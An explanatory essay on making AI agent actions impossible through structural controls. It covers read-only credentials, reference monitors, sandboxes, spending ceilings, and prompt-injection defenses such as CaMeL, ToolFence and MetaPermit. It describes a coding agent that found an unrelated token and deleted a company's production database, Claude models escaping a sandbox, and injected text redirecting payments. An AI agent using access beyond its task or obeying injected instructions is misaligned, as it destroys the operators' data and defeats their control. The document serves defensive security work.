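# Making AI Agent Actions Impossible or Merely Unlikely: What Instructions, Logs and Approvals Can Guarantee

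## What makes an action impossible rather than unlikely

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and continues until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. Its actions affect real files, accounts and databases, so anyone who deploys an agent soon has a list of things it must not do. Two kinds of control can restrict these actions. A structural control sits outside the model and leaves no working route to the action, whatever the model decides. A probabilistic control, such as a written instruction or an approval, makes the action less frequent but leaves a route to it open.

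Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) splits an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. Suppose a company's support agent may read the customer database but must not delete anything from it. The model only produces text, so it cannot touch the database directly. When it needs a customer's order history, it produces a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to perform a specific action, in this case running a query. That software, the harness, supplies the model's context (the instructions and documents the model works from), passes on its tool calls and applies permission rules. To run the query, the harness presents a credential, which is a key, token or account that the database accepts as proof of permission. If the agent also runs code, it usually does so in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks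 and programs it can reach.

The agent could delete customer records for several reasons. The model might misread a request to tidy up duplicate entries, or a user might ask for the deletion. A customer might also have typed something into the notes field of their own record that looks like an order to delete it, and the model might obey. This last case is called prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's own agents, sorts the risks similarly, into user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers. In each case the model produces a tool call that would delete customer records, and what happens next depends on the control in place.

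### One rule in four forms

The company could write "never delete customer records" into the prompt, but this would only influence the model's decision. If the model decides to delete records anyway, the harness passes the call on and the database executes it. Training has the same limit. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that when developers train a model never to do something, the resulting guarantee is "inherently conditional and statistical", meaning it holds with some probability that changes with the inputs and the context.

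The company could have the harness log every tool call. This would not prevent the deletion, but the record could greatly help people notice the loss, restore a backup and repair the agent, which would reduce the damage.

An approval step holds an action until a person or another model allows it. If the reviewer refuses the delete command, the records survive, but a reviewer who is tired or misreads the command may let it through. The chance of a deletion is the chance that the model proposes one multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate, which is the share of bad actions the reviewer allows. Approval can make a deletion much less likely, but it can't make one impossible because, as Anthropic puts it, "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate."

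Finally, an administrator could create a database account that has only the right to read, and give the harness that account's credential and no other. If the model issues a delete command, the harness passes it on, and the database server checks it against the account's rights and returns an error. Retrying, rephrasing the command or adding a justification doesn't change the result, because the server checks only the account and the command. An attacker who had taken over the model completely through prompt injection would get the same error. The protection depends on the administrator blocking every command that could destroy the data. An account that can't delete records but can overwrite them would still let the agent blank every row, so read-only access is safer than only removing the right to delete.

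### The impossible-or-tedious test

Anthropic applied this distinction to choosing controls in *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a guide published in May 2026 for companies that deploy agents. ("Zero trust" is a security approach in which every request must be verified, wherever it comes from.) The test is whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Rate limits, non-standard network ports, extra hops between machines and login codes sent by text message only make an attack tedious, and the guide argues that they weaken against an AI-driven adversary with "unlimited patience and near-zero per-attempt cost." Controls that remain effective include credentials locked to a piece of hardware, tokens that expire, and the absence of a network path. For doubtful cases, the guide recommends removing a capability rather than throttling it.

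The test began as advice about outside attackers. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026) draws the same contrast, with nearly the same examples, for an adversary who has broken into a company's network and wants to get further. Defenses against that adversary may not stop the agent itself. A hardware-bound credential stops a thief from using it on another machine, but the support agent is the legitimate holder of its credential and already runs on the right machine. An expiring token also does little if the agent oversteps while the token is valid. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), the blog post that announced the guide, warns that traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

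For an overstepping agent, the test must instead be whether any working route to the action remains, given everything the agent already holds. Several of the guide's preferred controls fail this test, but missing network paths and removed capabilities still pass. The guide also addresses this case with "least agency", a concept from the security organization OWASP that means restricting what each of an agent's tools can do, how often and where. One example is a database tool limited to read-only queries.

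An attacker who wants the records gone will keep looking for a way to delete them, whereas an agent that oversteps is more often trying to finish a task and deletes them as a shortcut or by mistake. A modest obstacle may therefore be enough to make the agent try another approach, but it would be unwise to count on that. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

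Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, accepts the guide's test and applies it to the guide's own baseline. The guide recommends short-lived tokens, but anyone who holds such a token can use it until it expires, so by the guide's standard a short life only makes theft tedious. Hardt would replace tokens with signatures made by a private key that never leaves the agent. The post promotes a protocol built on such signatures, so Hardt has a stake in the argument, but the criticism seems right. It also shows that the test has to be applied to a precisely specified action, because a control can make one action impossible while leaving a similar one possible. A ten-minute expiry makes it impossible to use a stolen token next week, but not within those ten minutes.

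Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents guide does not always require a control to make an action impossible. According to *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Pomerium, controls that only add friction no longer qualify even at the guide's lowest tier, yet consequential actions still require human approval. Strictly speaking, an approval step only adds a check and leaves the action possible. But some agents must sometimes be able to take a dangerous action, and no structural control can both permit an action and rule it out. A person has to judge each case when no rule can separate the good occasions from the bad ones in advance.

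#### Do attempts really cost nothing?

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a review that is scathing about the guide's history and missing sources, also objects to the phrase "near-zero per-attempt cost" because "token spend is not free" (tokens are the units of text by which AI companies bill). The reviewer keeps hitting usage limits in their own small experiments and reasons that attackers have budgets too. If so, a control that makes an attack a thousand times longer also makes it a thousand times more expensive, so friction still provides some protection.

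This is arithmetically correct. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attacker pays *c/p* on average for one success. Friction raises *c* or lowers *p*, and it deters anyone for whom the prize is worth less than *c/p*. But attempts can now cost very little. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda describes a case in which 1,000 AI attempts at finding software flaws cost under $20,000, or about $20 each, and found a bug that had survived 27 years of human and automated review. At $20 an attempt, a control that stops 99.9% of attempts costs an attacker around $20,000 to beat. That is enough to protect a hobby website, but it may not be enough for a customer database, and a prompt injection of a few lines should be cheaper to try than a hunt for bugs. The reviewer also grants that the guide's premise is "probably true enough" for now.

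The objection is much weaker for an overstepping agent, because nobody is paying specifically for attempts. The company pays for the agent to do its ordinary work, and each task gives it another chance to delete something it shouldn't. A more useful agent is given more tasks, so it has more of these chances.

### The reference monitor

Computer scientists had to define precisely what makes a barrier trustworthy long before there were AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried about attacks by users who had legitimate accounts and could write and run any program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the reference monitor, the solution chosen by a panel of experts. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against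 a list of what that program's user may do. The list is effectively a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the support agent's row, the cell under "customer database" would contain only "read".

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs have in effect become part of the security mechanism, and have to meet the same standards as the rest of it.
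- It must be tamper-proof. Otherwise an attacker simply changes the check.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Without that, nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

The study applied these requirements to a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which looks like a reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. It was also open to tampering, since testers had already broken in several times.

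Anderson thought that a narrower design, a secure query system, was feasible even on the hardware of the day, provided that it checked every reference to the database and that users could only run queries, not write general programs. Whoever sets up the support agent faces a similar choice. If the agent's only tool is a database query, the administrator has one point of access to control. If the agent can also run arbitrary code on a machine with other files and connections, each of those is a possible way around that control.

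The sentence in the prompt fails all three requirements. No separate check takes place, text that the model reads can change the outcome, and nobody can exhaustively analyze a large language model. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a reference monitor that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, and observe that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. They doubt that anyone can build provable defenses on such a component. A log isn't a reference monitor either, because it doesn't block any actions. An approval step can meet the first requirement if the harness holds every delete command for approval, but the person or model that decides is no easier to verify than the agent.

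The read-only account comes closest to meeting Anderson's requirements. The server checks every command that arrives through that account, and the agent can't change the account's rights. But a modern database server is a very large program, and no operator has verified all of it. In practice, people rely on the fact that many others have attacked the same software for years. That history is some evidence of security. Anthropic, for example, found that standard isolation software held up across its products while components it had built itself failed. Such evidence is still weaker than the verification Anderson asked for.

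### What repetition does to a small chance

How much does it matter that a route stays open, if the agent hardly ever takes it? Let *p* be the chance that the agent deletes records on any one task. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − *p*. If tasks are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a deletion is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one deletion is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

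If an action has a 0.1% chance of happening per task, the chance that it happens at least once in 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 4% per task, the chance reaches about 50% after 17 tasks. To keep the total risk over 1,000 tasks under 1%, the company would need the chance per task, *p*, to be around one in 100,000. If *p* is exactly zero, the total risk stays zero for any number of tasks, and this is the practical difference between a structural control and a very good probabilistic one.

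Tests can't show that an action has zero probability. The Decoder reports that when Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 against prompt injection in 129 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded. That is a strong result, but if the scenarios were independent draws, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce it about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

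The formula holds only when every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects another. Real attempts often break both conditions, and how they break them determines whether the formula's result is too high or too low.

The formula overstates a company's risk when deletions are correlated. Suppose that one company in a thousand has set up its support agent so that every task triggers a deletion, and that the other 999 companies' agents never delete anything. The average chance per task is again 0.1%, but the chance that a given company suffers a deletion over 1,000 tasks is also 0.1%, rather than 63%. The expected number of deletions across all the companies is the same, but they all happen at one company.

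Published attack figures show that repeated attempts make a successful prompt injection more likely, but by less than if each attempt were independent. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, in a setting where the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have reached 86% after only ten. The difference is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attempt. Anthropic's figures for the later Opus 4.7 are roughly 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts by attackers who adapt. That is about 50 to 60 times the single-attempt rate, but below the 9.5% expected from independent attempts.

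A low average failure rate can also hide a case in which failure is nearly certain. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving an agent a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Over 25 repeats of that prompt, the agent took the harmful action 24 times.

Adaptation, by contrast, makes the formula underestimate the risk, because *p* rises as the attacker learns from each failure. If a hypothetical attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success and doubles it after every failure, the chance of succeeding within ten tries is 72%, compared with 1% without learning. An agent can adapt in a similar way within a single task if it meets an error and tries another approach.

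When a worm or a network of hijacked computers attacks a given target today, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed, because they are copies of one another. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, argues that AI may change this, since intelligent attackers could make every attempt different or learn as they go. But Lohn also finds that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can make up for much larger increases in the scale of attacks. Adding a check that misses one bad action in ten cuts *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to a tenth of its value, which offsets a tenfold rise in attempts. Three such checks offset a thousandfold rise. This is the strongest argument for stacking probabilistic controls, but it depends on the checks failing independently, and a second reviewer with the same blind spot as the first adds little protection.

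### Impossible under which assumptions

Even a structural control's guarantee depends on conditions. Anderson wrote that the reference monitor's guarantee holds only if the system has correctly identified every user, its premises and communications are physically secure, and the hardware works. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a security assessment covers only one version of the trusted software, one set of request types and one policy. If any of these components changes, someone has to repeat the assessment.

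The support agent is unable to delete records only if several ordinary conditions hold. No file that the agent can open contains an administrator's password. None of its other tools, such as a maintenance service with wider rights, deletes records on its behalf. The server enforces account rights correctly, and nobody has widened the agent's rights since the last check. Any of these conditions can fail, and real barriers have failed in similar ways. For example, data left one of Anthropic's sandboxes through a network address that the company had deliberately approved.

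The read-only account still differs from the probabilistic controls, even though the administrator may be wrong about whether its conditions hold, because the risk of failure doesn't build up with use. If the administrator is 99% sure that all the conditions hold, the risk of a deletion is at most 1% over a thousand tasks, and still at most 1% over a million, as long as nothing changes. This is because the uncertainty is about a fixed fact, which the administrator can check by opening the files, listing the tools and reading the grants. No comparable inspection can show what a model will decide on its next task. The full guarantee is that no tool call by the agent can delete a customer record as long as the read-only account is the only credential the agent can reach, no other tool deletes records for it, the server enforces the account's rights and nobody changes them.

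## Taking away the agent's ability to act

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It looked for another, found a token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume that held PocketOS's live data at its hosting company, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

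The agent had an instruction that nearly covered this. It later quoted the rule to Crane as forbidding destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. But the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, which lets other programs send requests to the company's systems. Any rule that names commands has this gap, because the same data can be deleted through a database client, a script or a request to whoever owns the disks. The first step is therefore to write down the forbidden action as an effect ("production data is lost") and then find everything the agent can reach that could cause it.

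### Working backwards from the effect

For the support agent, the effect to prevent is the loss of customer records, so the administrator starts with where the records are stored. They are in a database on a storage volume, which belongs to an account at a hosting company. The records can be lost if someone deletes or overwrites rows, drops a table, deletes the volume or closes the account. For each of these operations, the administrator finds out which credentials permit it and where copies of them are kept, including in old scripts and configuration files. The administrator then checks which of those credentials the agent can use, either directly or by asking something else to act for it.

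Any route by which an agent can destroy data requires four things: a tool that can send the request, a network path to the system, a credential the system accepts, and an operation that destroys the data once the system accepts the request. Removing any one of them closes the route. At PocketOS, the agent had a command line, an open connection to Railway, the stray token, and an API call that deleted volumes immediately.

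It usually helps to look for a link that many routes share. If a dozen scripts on a machine can wipe the database and all use the same administrator password, moving that password out of the agent's reach blocks them all at once, while removing the scripts blocks them one by one. Other agents can also be routes. If the support agent can send requests to a maintenance agent that holds an administrator's credential, it can bring about anything the maintenance agent will do on request.

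A list of dangers is a poor basis for permissions because nobody can block a route they have not found. The usual answer is default-deny, which means allowing only what the task needs. Security specialists at Amazon's cloud division AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organization, consider default-deny at each tool call the most important design pattern for agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. The list of dangerous routes is still useful for checking whether any permitted action leads to the unwanted effect. Default-deny takes more work at first, because each forgotten permission blocks a legitimate task until someone adds it, but when everything is allowed by default, a forgotten prohibition goes unnoticed until the agent does damage.

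### Removing tools, and checking again at the call

The harness puts descriptions of the available tools into the model's context. If it leaves out the description of a deletion tool, the model will rarely try to call that tool. But this only changes the model's input, so the model might still call the tool if it appeared earlier in the conversation or has a common name. The harness therefore has to check each call as it arrives and reject any call to a tool that isn't on the permitted list. The removed tool then never runs, whatever the model writes.

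Removing a tool takes little effort or upkeep, but it guarantees only that the agent can't use that tool. A command line counts as one tool but can start almost any program on the machine. Software makers can narrow such general tools by removing dangerous operations. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how version 8 of Prisma, a toolkit for working with databases, dropped its reset command for this reason. An agent can't run the removed command, but if it has the database password, it can still delete the tables through another program.

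An agent can also call a permitted tool with any argument the tool accepts. A support agent with a general "run query" tool can run any query that its database account allows. Replacing that tool with "look up an order by its number" greatly reduces the mistakes the agent can make, but the company has to build another tool whenever the agent takes on a new kind of task.

### Narrowing the credential

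Limits on credentials cover more routes than limits on tools because the receiving system enforces them. A read-only database account blocks deletions from the agent's query tool, from a script the agent has written and from any other program that uses the account. Ideally, each credential covers one task and one resource, permits only the operations the task needs, and expires soon after the task ends.

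Making credentials expire quickly mainly protects against misuse of those left over from earlier tasks. PocketOS's stray token had been created to add and remove web domains. If it had expired an hour after that job, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. Having the harness add the credential after the model has produced a request also helps, because the agent then has no copy to use elsewhere.

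The drawbacks of narrow, short-lived credentials are mostly administrative. A person or program has to issue a new credential for each task, and jobs that run longer than expected fail partway through when their credentials expire. A company is also limited to the scopes its suppliers offer, so if a hosting company sells only full-access tokens, the customer can't make a narrower one.

### Acting only with the user's own rights

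Many agents use one powerful account to serve many people. A user can then ask the agent for something they couldn't get directly, and whether the agent refuses depends on the model. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because the agent uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

The AWS and SANS specialists recommend applying the requesting user's permissions when the agent retrieves data, and filtering the results before they enter the model's context. Once a record is in the context, only the model's behavior keeps it out of an answer. If the database returns only the customer's own orders, the agent can't reveal another customer's orders, however it is prompted.

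This doesn't protect against actions that the user is entitled to take. Crane could presumably have deleted PocketOS's database, so an agent with all of Crane's rights could have too. The agent should therefore have only the rights that the user has and the task requires. If an administrator asks the support agent to summarize complaints, the agent can't delete anything, because the task doesn't require deletion even though the administrator is allowed to do it.

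Agents that run overnight have no requesting user, so someone has to define an identity for them. Companies also tend to discover that their employees can open far more than they need. People rarely look through old folders, but an agent that searches everything it can open will quickly reveal these permission mistakes.

### Limits on files and networks

Coding agents need to run programs that nobody has written yet, so no list of tools can describe in advance what they will do. The operating system can still limit what those programs do, because it checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection. A sandbox makes it refuse any attempt outside a permitted set. Programs that the agent starts inherit the same limits, so writing a new script doesn't get around them. A coding agent that can open only the folder it is working on can't find a token in another project's files.

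These checks look only at files and addresses, not at what a request means. Suppose an agent has to contact Railway to update the staging environment. The address that accepts the update also accepts deletions in production, so a rule about addresses can't permit one and block the other. A proxy, a program that inspects each outgoing request, could separate them, but someone would have to write rules for another company's API and revise them whenever it changed. Tight network limits also break ordinary work, such as downloading a software library, and developers then add exceptions. Sandboxes have also failed in practice, so switching one on isn't enough.

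Network limits are often the easiest way to keep customer data from leaving the company. The AWS and SANS specialists warn against giving one agent all three of sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because injected text could then make the agent send the data out. An agent that summarizes customer complaints needs the first two, but it can usually work without an outside connection. Without one, it can't send the records out even if it follows an injected instruction.

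### Ceilings on spending and calls

Some actions have to stay available because the agent needs them to do its job, and the harm comes from how many times it takes them. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes an agent that corrected anomalies in a financial services company's accounting ledger. The agent met a corrupted empty value, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying new corrections, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. No attacker was involved. The loop also disrupted live transactions, because the agent could write directly to the billing databases. Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, and Pogorelec (2026) also reports it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

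Churchill argues for a limit that software checks before each paid call. If the call would exceed the limit, the software blocks it, stops the agent and notifies a person. At the average price in this case, a little over $3 a call, a limit of 200 calls would have kept the bill under $700.

A spending alert is much weaker because cost data arrives late. InfoQ (2026) reports that on AWS, a call appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost reaches the billing data about a day later. Even with an automatic cutoff, the overspending roughly equals the spending rate multiplied by the delay. The accounting agent spent around $830 a minute, so a cutoff delayed by five minutes would have let it spend about $4,200 more, and one delayed by a day would not have helped. Google Cloud has a preview feature that halts a project's use of a service in "near real-time" when its budget runs out, which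 would limit the overspending to a small fraction of what a daily check allows.

A ceiling limits the size of a loss but doesn't prevent the first wrong action. It would have stopped the accounting agent's spending early, but even a few bad writes to a billing database can disrupt transactions. Churchill's remedy is to let the agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies. The counter also has to cover everything the agent can start. If an agent can launch ten copies of itself with separate budgets, the real ceiling is ten times the intended one. A limit that suits a normal day may also stop legitimate work at the end of the month, so someone has to keep adjusting it.

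### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of action

An email assistant has to be able to send email, but its owner doesn't want a stranger's message to determine what it sends or to whom. A list of permitted tools can't express that restriction. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs for this problem. All six require that untrusted text, once the agent has read it, cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. To achieve this, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give up on general-purpose agents, which they think are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

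Suppose a user asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". An ordinary agent reads the calendar before deciding what to do next, so an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a meeting invitation can influence that decision. Under the plan-then-execute pattern, the model must commit to its actions before it reads the calendar. It plans two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email the result to John Doe's address, and ordinary software carries them out. The invitation's text arrives too late to add a third call or change the address, but it can still change the body of the email, so the boss might receive a false schedule.

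*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a full system called CaMeL. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program. For the schedule, the program reads the calendar, has a second model format the entries and sends the result to John Doe. The second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools, and the privileged model never sees what the calendar contains. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. If a label reserved a medical appointment for the user alone, the interpreter could refuse to email it to John Doe, whereas a fixed plan would have let the email through. John Doe could still receive a false schedule, though, because the labels don't show whether a calendar entry is true.

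Simpler jobs allow stricter designs. A customer service agent can use the action-selector pattern, in which the model picks from a fixed menu of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never sees the results. If the menu doesn't include deletion, the agent can't delete anything. For sorting invoices, a separate model can read each file and return only "yes" or "no" to whether it is an invoice, so the most a malicious file can do is cause the model to count it as one.

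A fixed plan can't specify every detail in advance when the task depends on what the agent finds. If the user asks the assistant to send the schedule to "whoever I'm meeting at noon", the address has to come from the calendar, so whoever wrote the calendar entry chooses the recipient. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes outside text that fills in a detail of an action the user has authorized from text that tries to authorize something new. Its system, SARA, allows outside text to suggest an action, but the action needs separate support from the user's request and from earlier authorized steps. An address doesn't become authorized by appearing repeatedly in the agent's history. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in the four main test settings. A model still makes the judgments about meaning, and the paper doesn't assume they are always correct.

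#### Checking the arguments of a call

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that keep the expected tool but change one argument. For example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and injected text gets it to pay the $100 to Mallory instead. A filter that checks only the tool's name would allow both payments.

ToolFence has a model turn the user's request into permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted. In this case, the permission covers one payment of $100 to BillPay. A program with no model in it then checks every call. It blocks the payment to Mallory because the recipient is wrong, and it blocks a second payment to BillPay because the first has used up the permission. If the agent needs a permission that wasn't in the original set, a separate model decides whether to grant it.

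Li and colleagues compared several defenses on four benchmarks, including AgentDojo and AgentLAB. AgentDojo contains simulated office, travel and banking tasks with injected instructions, and AgentLAB spreads an attack over many records that the agent meets during a long task. These are their results with the model Qwen3-max:

| Defense | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Tasks completed without attack, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentLAB |
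|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 76.3% |
| Tool filter | 1.5% | 48.3% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 43.1% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 0% | 64.3% | 29.4% |

On AgentDojo, ToolFence matched CaMeL's security and lost only two percentage points of usefulness. In a timed subset, it took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took almost 13 times as long. However, ToolFence's developers measured both systems, and CaMeL's usefulness seems to depend a lot on the setup, since another 2026 paper cites a completion rate of 77% for it on AgentDojo.

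Most of the security comes from the checks on arguments. On a third benchmark, with the model Llama3.3-70B, removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewer that grants missing permissions barely changed security, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which is lower than the 40.1% completed by an agent with no defense.

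The reviewer is also vulnerable to long attacks. An attacker can spread instructions over several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the reviewer may then grant too much. In a separate test, all five harmful calls that ToolFence wrongly allowed came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. No check on where a value came from can catch this, because the value did come from the user.

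#### Letting a model describe and fixed rules decide

In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a model answers five multiple-choice questions about each proposed call: whether the user wants an action at all, whether the goal is clear, whether the action risks irreversible harm or a leak, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the request justifies the arguments. Fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. If Alice asks for a refund to Bob and an injected note redirects the money to Eve, the model should answer that the tool serves the goal but the request doesn't justify the recipient, and a rule then blocks the payment. The agent receives the reason and can try again with Bob's account.

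MetaPermit cut attack success against Qwen3-235B from 26.49% to zero over 7,545 attacks. The agent completed the user's task in 50.13% of the attacked runs, compared with 62.37% without a defense. Most of the loss came from three sets of open-ended tasks, where completion fell from between 45% and 69% to between 9% and 19%. MetaPermit still improves on CaMeL, which completed none of those tasks, but few companies would deploy an agent that fails at least four out of five of them.

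The attacks used five fixed templates and didn't adapt to the defense, so Ma and colleagues also tested the system on 95 known malicious calls, together with injected text written with full knowledge of the rules. None got through, although the injected text lowered the risk rating for about one call in six. With only 95 calls tested, the true failure rate could still be around 3%.

MetaPermit's decisions also vary. When Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 requests 20 times, only 42% of the requests got the same decision every time. The figure was 32% for a model that decides directly, whereas a database server checking a read-only account would return the same error all 20 times. Ma and colleagues call their guarantee "architectural rather than semantic", meaning that the rules always treat the same answers in the same way, but nothing ensures that the answers are right.

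The same is true of ToolFence. Once a permission names BillPay, injected text can't redirect the payment, and this guarantee is structural under the usual assumptions. But a model writes or grants the permission, and it has some probability of getting it wrong. For a task that never changes, such as emailing a nightly report to the same address, an administrator can write the permission by hand so that the barrier doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

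### Making the action harmless

Sometimes an agent has to be able to delete things, for example because it manages test databases that are created and deleted every day. Even then, it may be possible to keep a deletion from destroying data immediately. With delayed deletion, the system hides the data at once and erases it only after a waiting period, during which anyone with the right permission can restore it.

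A delay before deletion protects data only if every way of deleting the data goes through the delay and the agent cannot shorten it. Railway met neither condition in April 2026. People who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Agents tend to use the API instead, and it deleted volumes immediately, as a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread from a customer who had lost a database on April 13.

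Someone also has to notice the deletion in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company where nobody looks at the system over the weekend would need a longer window. Longer windows use more storage and keep data that somebody may have had good reasons to erase.

Backups protect against more kinds of loss, including overwritten data, as long as the agent can't destroy them too. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend immutable backups, which nobody can alter for a set period, in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. The most that can then be lost is whatever changed since the last backup, which is up to a day's bookings if backups run nightly. Restoring takes time, so backups protect much better against losing data than against customers being unable to use the system.

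Neither method helps with effects outside the company's own systems. Nobody can take back a leaked customer list. The company can hold an outgoing email or payment in a queue for ten minutes so people can cancel it, but once sent, it has the same effect as if there had been no delay.

### What would have saved PocketOS's data

Crane and Railway agree on the sequence of events but disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to a single project or even one environment within it. PocketOS had created a token that covered its whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's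 setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

Abdelwahab seems to be right about environments and resources, but Crane has a point about operations. The narrower tokens in Abdelwahab's list are limited in where they work but not, as described, in what they can do there. PocketOS wanted a token for managing web domains. If those domains belonged to the production environment, even the narrowest token could probably have deleted the production volume. A token limited to domain changes could not have done so, but Railway apparently didn't offer one.

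It is less clear why the agent deleted the volume at all. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but a model's explanation after the fact is newly generated text and weak evidence of what caused the action. The missing barriers are easier to establish, and any one of the following changes would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller:

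| What was open | Single change that closes it | Limits of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could read a file unrelated to its task | Restrict its file access to the staging project | Fails if the project's own files contain a powerful token |
| The token still worked long after its creation | Revoke it once the domain work is finished | The token remains dangerous while that work goes on |
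| The token could delete volumes | Use a token that can only change domains | Depends on Railway offering one |
| The agent could contact Railway's API | Block the address | Also blocks legitimate changes to staging |
| The API deleted volumes at once | Delay every deletion by 48 hours | The service is down until someone undoes the deletion |
| The backups that PocketOS could use disappeared with the volume | Keep a copy under a separate account | Loses whatever changed since the last copy |

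PocketOS could have made four of these changes without Railway's help. Restricting file access looks like the best, since the staging task didn't require the file with the token, and the same limit would have hidden any other stray credentials outside the project. The separate copy would have been the most valuable if everything else had failed, because the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS's customers spent that Saturday without records of the people arriving to collect their cars.

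Railway restored the database from offsite copies it had kept for disasters such as hardware failure. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes 30 hours of chaos at the company before the restoration. Railway has since changed its API so that all deletions wait 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that with it "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is true, at most, of an agent with no other means of access. If PocketOS had installed the new connection but left the old token on the disk, the agent could still have used that token to reach the same API in the same way.

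## Checking that the barrier holds

PocketOS could have made every one of those changes and still overlooked a route to its data. Anthropic reports that its engineers have put the most effort into containment, which means limiting what an agent is able to do, and that many of the most surprising security failures have happened there as well. A claim that an agent can't do something rests on five assumptions:

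- The barrier's settings are correct.
- No second route leads to the same effect.
- The software that enforces the barrier has no flaw the agent can exploit.
- Nothing the agent may still do can cause the same harm.
- If part of the barrier fails, it refuses the action instead of allowing it.

When one of these assumptions is false, nothing looks wrong, because the agent carries on with its ordinary work. Someone has to test the assumptions deliberately, and they need different checks.

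### Trying the forbidden action

The settings are the easiest part to check. The administrator of the support agent's database should read the account's rights from the running server, because a settings file may differ from what the server is using. The administrator then uses the agent's credential, from inside the agent's sandbox, to try the forbidden action of deleting a record. This test is done on a copy of the database that has the same accounts and rights.

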